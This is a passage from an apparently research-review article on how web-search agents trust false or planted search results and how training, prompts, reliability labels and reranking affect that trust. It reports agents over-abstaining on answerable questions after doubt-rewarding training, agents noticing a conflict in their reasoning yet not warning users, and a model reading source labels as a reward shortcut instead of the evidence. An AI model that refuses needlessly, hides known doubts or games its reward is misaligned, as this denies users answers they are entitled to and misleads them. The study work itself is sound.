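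Wan and colleagues credit much of this advantage to live search in training, but the agents differ in many other ways. WebSailor, for example, learned from carefully constructed questions. Such choices can affect scores substantially. In their own experiments, Wan and colleagues always trained on the live web, yet they raised their agent's score from 61.4% to 71.1% by changing the reward, the algorithm, the training questions and the handling of errors. That gain is larger than the margin by which Search-R1 trails DeepResearcher or ASearcher.

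The comparison also measures accuracy rather than trust. An agent may do better on the web because it writes better queries or handles long pages better, and still trust whatever it finds. To measure trust, a study would have to give both kinds of agent the same false pages. Yang and colleagues did this for seven published agents, but none had trained on the live web. ZeroSearch comes closest, as it trained on passages that a language model wrote to imitate search results. It was the easiest of the seven to mislead, so replacing Wikipedia with other text does not by itself make an agent more careful.

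### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would start several training runs from one base model and keep the questions, reward, prompt and number of steps the same. Only the text would differ:

- **Clean text** would be a corpus like Wiki-18, but with the missing documents restored so that the agent does not learn to guess.
- **Unmarked falsehoods** would replace the answer in a fixed share of the relevant passages, with nothing to show which passages had changed.
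- **Marked falsehoods** would have the same number of changed passages, but most of them would appear under certain site names.
- **Live web results** would come from an ordinary search engine, with a saved copy of every page so that people could check a sample for accuracy.

In the two versions with falsehoods, the gold answers would stay true, and the correct answer would still appear elsewhere in the corpus. Otherwise the agent could earn the reward only by answering from memory, as in *SOAR*. The clean and unmarked versions should also include site names, assigned at random, so that all the agents see site names but differ in whether those names are informative.

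The share of false passages has to be chosen carefully, because with the illustrative numbers used earlier for the value of checking, an agent gains from checking only if fewer than 72% of relevant claims are right. An agent trained on a corpus with 5% false passages might therefore learn no caution, except on questions the model can already answer. The researchers would also have to count how often the agent rejects a false passage and then succeeds. If that almost never happens, a failure to learn caution would be stronger evidence about the starting model than about the corpus.

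Two projects have built roughly this kind of training text. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (2026) describes 1,300 training questions, each with a fixed set of search results that mixes supporting evidence with misleading text. The training environment in *MetaResearcher* (2026) contains invented articles that imitate prestigious journals, and groups of apparently credible experts who contradict each other. Either could supply the falsehoods, but each would need a matching agent trained on a clean version of the same material for comparison.

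After training, every agent and the untrained model would answer the same new questions using sources whose reliability the researchers had set, for example at 97%, 80% and 60%. Some tests should hand the agent a fixed set of pages and others should let it search freely, because believing a false page and stopping too early are different faults. The researchers would record the override rate, how often the agent accepts a true claim that corrects its own mistake, and how often it abstains. They should also test each agent's memory again without search, since training may have changed it. The main possible causes predict different override rates:

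| If the main cause is | After clean text | After unmarked falsehoods | After marked falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | Higher than in the untrained model | Lower than after clean text, for all sources alike | Lower than after clean text, mainly for unreliable sources |
| The outcome reward | Higher than in the untrained model | About as high as after clean text | About as high as after clean text |
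| The starting model | Same as in the untrained model | Same as in the untrained model | Same as in the untrained model |

Comparing the live-web agent with the clean-text one would show whether ordinary web results contain enough errors, and enough visible signs of them, for an agent to learn caution in practice. It would not identify the cause of any difference between the two agents, because web pages differ from Wikipedia in date, coverage and style as well as accuracy.

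The test would have to be larger than most existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two override rates near 50%, the researchers would need to ask each agent about 1,600 questions that the model can answer without searching. Yang and colleagues calculated their rates for Search-R1 from about 290. Each version would also need several training runs, because two runs of the same recipe can differ by 6 points.

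None of these runs would be expensive. Yang and colleagues' full training method takes about two hours on four GPUs, so five runs on each of the three fixed corpora would take about 30 hours on the same machine. One of their runs has 28,800 episodes in its reinforcement-learning stage. At two or three searches per episode and Google's price of $5 per thousand searches, one live-web run would cost about $360 in search fees.

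## Making trust depend on the source

Making an agent doubt everything is the simplest way to make it less credulous, but the agent then loses much of the benefit of searching. In *EchoSpec*, Yang and colleagues tested several defences on the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, including MADAM-RAG, in which several copies of a model debate the retrieved passages. Among questions the model had answered correctly, a single planted passage misled it on 7% with MADAM-RAG and 42% without it. But with MADAM-RAG, the model abstained on 76% of questions when the corpus contained no planted passages.

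Training that rewards doubt can overshoot in the same way. Yang and colleagues' own method gives 1 for a right answer backed by the original article, 0 for abstaining on an answerable question and −λ for a wrong answer. An agent that has found the article and is right with probability *p* should answer whenever *p* is above λ/(1 + λ), which is only 9% when λ is 0.1. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels λ when no attempt succeeds. In a group with one abstention and four wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer −0.5, whether λ is 0.1 or 10. With λ at 0.1, abstention on answerable questions rose to between 61% and 79% within 50 steps. Yang and colleagues removed the division to fix this, but their finished agent still abstained on 28% of questions whose evidence was intact, not far below the 38% for questions whose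 evidence they had deleted.

An agent with calibrated trust loses less accuracy, because it doubts mainly the sources that are often wrong. To learn this, it needs varied sources, visible source cues and a reward for using them. The cues can be imperfect, within limits. In the earlier example, the agent's memory is right 70% of the time, and its pages come equally from sources that are right 97% and 60% of the time. If a label identifies the kind of source correctly with probability *a*, a page labelled unreliable is right with probability 0.97(1 − *a*) + 0.6*a*. This is lower than the memory's 0.7 only if *a* is above about 0.73. With a less accurate label, the agent should still accept every page.

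### Learning what a tag means

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) shows that a language model can learn which of two sources to believe, even when only a meaningless tag identifies each source. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced the names with random aliases, so the model might learn that "xyz" was a queen. Separate definitions linked each alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers in the training data, and definitions with the other never did.

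In a second stage, they trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, then asked it questions about them. It answered better when the definition had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this internalising the definition, meaning that the model treats it as true when answering related questions. The second-stage training included no questions, so it didn't reward the model for treating the two tags differently. The model had learned the difference earlier and applied it to new text.

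The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and also appeared in Llama 2 with 7 billion. The tags made no difference when they did not predict accuracy. When they predicted it 95% of the time, the model internalised false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though its training questions contradicted the false ones.

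The experiment used toy data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no conclusive explanation for the result. On a test that asked directly for the person's name, the model did better with definitions that had a new tag than with those that had the reliable one. It may therefore have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one. The tags also affected what fine-tuning stored in the model's weights, whereas a search agent has to judge passages in its context. When the researchers put the definitions in the prompt instead, the model used them, but the effect did not appear. Experiments from 2026 are closer to a search agent's situation because they label text that the model reads before it answers.

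### How agents treat altered search results

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, by a different Yang and colleagues, tested 14 models on 418 factual questions. The agents wrote their own queries to a web search service and got up to five results each time. Before the agents saw the results, another model rewrote the relevant passages to give a false answer, which was plausible, unrelated or invented. For a question asking who the German chancellor is, the plausible answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The unrelated one was "11", the answer to a different question, and the invented one was the name Teslan Fengrave. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

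| False answer | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Unrelated | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Invented | 36.9% | 26.8% |

For plausible answers, the override rate ranged from 21% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 76% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 of the questions and found override rates between 33% and 40%. Without searching, all 14 models in the main test correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. When given altered search results, several of them instead named Albert II, a monkey that had flown earlier but never reached orbit.

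This test is severe because the rewriting removed the right answer from every result but kept the sites' domain names. An agent that searched again found the same false answer, often on a reputable site. Some of the 56.4% is reasonable deference, as in other tests that edit good pages. Giving "11" as the name of a chancellor is harder to excuse, because that answer makes no sense however reliable the source is.

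Some agents sometimes had a reason to doubt a false answer but didn't tell the user. Two Qwen models that expose their full reasoning adopted the plausible false answer in a combined 1,401 runs. In those runs, the smaller model's reasoning mentioned a conflict 50% of the time and the right answer 18% of the time, compared with 59% and 29% for the larger model. Only one of the 1,401 replies warned the user. The models didn't necessarily know better every time, because a model can mention the right answer and then dismiss it.

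### Prompts and labels

Yang and colleagues then tested several remedies on six of the models. They told the agent to compare the results with what it already knew (the "compare" prompt), to run a different query when a result conflicted with its knowledge ("verify"), or to report conflicting claims ("disclose"). In other runs, they attached a reliability label to every result and told the agent to consider it.

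| Condition | Accuracy with correct results | Adoption of plausible false answers |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Compare | 90.9% | 67.6% |
| Verify | 94.2% | 70.0% |
| Disclose | 93.3% | 72.0% |
| "Low" reliability label | Not measured | 70.3% |
| "High" reliability label | Not measured | 74.9% |

The "compare" prompt reduced adoption most, but it also lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct results from 90.7% to 71.5%. Accuracy changed by less than a point for each of the other models. In the tests with altered results, the prompt roughly halved the number of questions on which Qwen3-30B received a false answer. The prompt was meant to make the model weigh the evidence, but it probably led the model to stop searching and answer from memory.

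The "verify" prompt did not measurably reduce accuracy, and the test probably understates its benefit because a second query in the test could only return more altered results. On the real web, a second query might find a page with the right answer.

The labels had a modest effect. All six models adopted false answers less often with "low" than with "high", by an average of 4.4 points on matched questions. Numbers worked no better. Models told that every result had a reliability of 0.10 still adopted the false answer 71.5% of the time. Source names hardly mattered, with adoption at 72.4% for results labelled "Wikipedia" and 71.1% for "X". No label had a significant effect when models were not instructed to consider the labels. All results in a run had the same label, so the agent could never choose one with a better label. The labels were tested only on false results, so it is unknown how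 much they reduce accuracy when results are correct.

### Post-training and steering

Retraining the models helped little. The table shows the change in accuracy when search results were correct, followed by the change in how often the models adopted false results, both in percentage points. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, here one that resists a false result and one that adopts it.

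| Training method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers, some of which resist false results | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
| DPO | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only DPO lowered adoption in all three models, and the reduction was clearly larger than chance only in Qwen3-30B. GRPO hardly changed adoption, although half of its training prompts contained false search results and it rewarded correct answers. This suggests that false text in training may not be enough to make an agent sceptical, but the run was small, with one pass over 452 questions and four attempts per prompt. In three-quarters of the prompts with false results, the model could get the right answer only from memory, and none of the results had a reliability label. Training of this kind can therefore teach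 a model to rely on memory, but not to prefer one source to another.

Activation steering changes a model's internal state as it generates an answer. Yang and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activations after correct and after false tool outputs, then added a multiple of that difference to the activations. They tried this only with a tool that runs code, so its effect on search is unknown. At a low strength, steering cut Qwen3-30B's adoption of false outputs from 58% to 45% without reducing accuracy on correct outputs. At four times that strength, adoption fell to 3%, but accuracy on correct outputs fell from 100% to 10%. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 31B benefited less.

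### When the label decides too much

Training can also make a model rely too heavily on labels. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models a claim and several pieces of evidence, each labelled with the reliability of its source. The model had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. It also gave its confidence and indicated whether to search further. They then swapped the "high" and "low" labels without changing the text.

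Confidence and requests for more searching nearly always changed in the sensible direction, but the verdict often changed too. For example, one claim was that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two figures from the agency's website. When the site was labelled "high", a model trained with GRPO judged the claim supported. When the site was labelled "low", the model judged the evidence insufficient.

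Swapping the labels changed 10.5% of the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's confident verdicts on 984 real-world claims. After GRPO training, it changed 15.0%, although the labels were not part of the reward. A likely reason is that every claim with a low-reliability source in the training data was false, so a model could earn the reward by reading the label instead of the evidence.

Su and colleagues count every changed verdict as a mistake because, in their view, labels should affect only confidence and further searching. That rule is too strict for a search agent, which may be right to withhold an answer when its only source is poor. All of the increase in changed verdicts after training came from verdicts that moved to or from "insufficient", while reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. Reversals are harder to defend, especially when every trusted source loses its rating at once,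 because losing those ratings gives no reason to believe the opposite.

They also tried training on each claim twice, once with the labels exchanged, keeping the correct verdict the same. This reduced the share of changed verdicts in the 4-billion-parameter model from 8.9% to 7.8% without lowering accuracy, but had no detectable effect at 8 billion. Training a search agent this way could make it rely too little on the labels. If exchanged labels appear as often as genuine ones, the labels carry no information, and the agent has no reason to use them when two pages disagree.

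### WebFilter: rewarding restricted searches

An agent can also avoid poor sources by choosing where to search. Dai and colleagues built WebFilter, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent trained with GRPO on live Google results. Its prompt explains search operators, such as "site:" to restrict a query to one website and "after:" to exclude older pages. It also lists some trusted domains, including wikipedia.org.

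The reward adds two things to the usual score for the answer. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judges whether the answer is correct and whether the operators helped to find it, and these two judgements make up 60% of the main score. Word overlap with the gold answer makes up the rest. The agent also earns 0.1 if it would otherwise score nothing but used an operator in at least one query.

The agent used operators in fewer than 10% of queries when it got no reward for using them, even though the prompt described them. The reward raised that to over 75%. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct.

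| Question set | Neither addition | Payment for operators | Payment and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63.6 | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| TriviaQA | 82.6 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| HotpotQA | 59.9 | 60.1 | 65.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 58.2 | 65.3 | 67.5 |
| MuSiQue | 26.2 | 27.6 | 29.0 |
| Bamboogle | 65.8 | 65.2 | 74.3 |

The average rises from 59.4 to 61.4 with the reward and to 64.1 when the judge is added. WebFilter leads DeepResearcher, another agent trained on live search, by at most 1.5 points on any of the six sets. On Bamboogle, 1.5 points is two questions, so the lead could easily be chance.

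In one example, WebFilter restricted a search about film release dates to IMDb. In another, the first search returned an astronomer and a psychologist with similar names, and the agent checked the occupation on Wikipedia. These searches are sensible, but the reward does not require good judgement about sources. The agent earns the 0.1 for using any operator, including "AND", and for restricting a search to a bad site as much as to a good one. The preference for particular domains came at least partly from the prompt. Dai and colleagues did not plant false pages, so the gains may come from more precise queries rather than better sources.

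### Choices for someone building a training corpus

**Keeping addresses and dates in the passages** takes little work, and an agent cannot learn to use cues it never sees. It can learn nothing from addresses if every passage comes from Wikipedia, but it could learn from dates. A corpus might contain copies of Wikipedia from several years, with questions about a particular year, so that the agent earns more reward by choosing the right copy. The tag experiment is the best evidence that training can give meaning to an arbitrary marker, but it also shows the danger of doing so. If one site is right 95% of the time, the agent may learn to believe the domain name even when better evidence contradicts it. The corpus should therefore include questions on which the usually reliable site is wrong and another passage proves the error. Most websites the agent later encounters will be new to it, so its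 builders should also keep some sites out of training and test how far it trusts them.

**Mixing sources of differing reliability** should teach an agent to accept a claim from a good site and to look for a second source when a poor site makes the same claim. The evidence for this is indirect. The *EchoSpec* agent trained with false passages that had no source cues, and it learned to look for the original article. A single planted passage then misled it 14% of the time, and it remained harder to mislead when it used retrievers it had not trained on. The obvious next step is to add site names to such a corpus. As in the experiment proposed earlier, enough claims must be false to pass the break-even point for checking, and the truth must appear elsewhere in the corpus, which it did not in *SOAR*. If a language model writes only the false passages, the agent may learn to recognise the model's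 style instead of the source. In *EchoSpec*, Yang and colleagues worded true and false claims alike, but a simple word-frequency classifier could still tell them apart somewhat better than chance.

**Training on live search** exposes the agent to real addresses, dates and errors, and to search operators that a frozen corpus lacks. WebFilter shows that an agent can learn to use those operators. The agent may still learn little doubt if the top results nearly always answer the training questions correctly, because accepting the first result then earns as much reward as it does on Wikipedia. Old gold answers can even train the agent to favor outdated pages. If the recorded answer names a former office-holder, the agent scores 1 for believing an outdated page and 0 for believing a current one.

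A builder could instead have the retriever take each document's source into account when ranking. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplied each document's relevance score by a fixed weight for its source type, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers to 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a small test with 120 health documents and ten queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of deliberately misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and those falsely labelled as reputable were harder to suppress. Such a filter can protect a finished agent, but if it works well during training, the agent again sees mostly reliable text and gets little practice at doubting the rest.

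For most builders, a saved collection of real web pages is probably the best starting point. It keeps the pages' addresses and dates, costs nothing per search, and lets people check a sample of pages and adjust the share of false claims. Live search is more useful as a final test, as long as builders save the pages the agent reads and check which of its claims were false.
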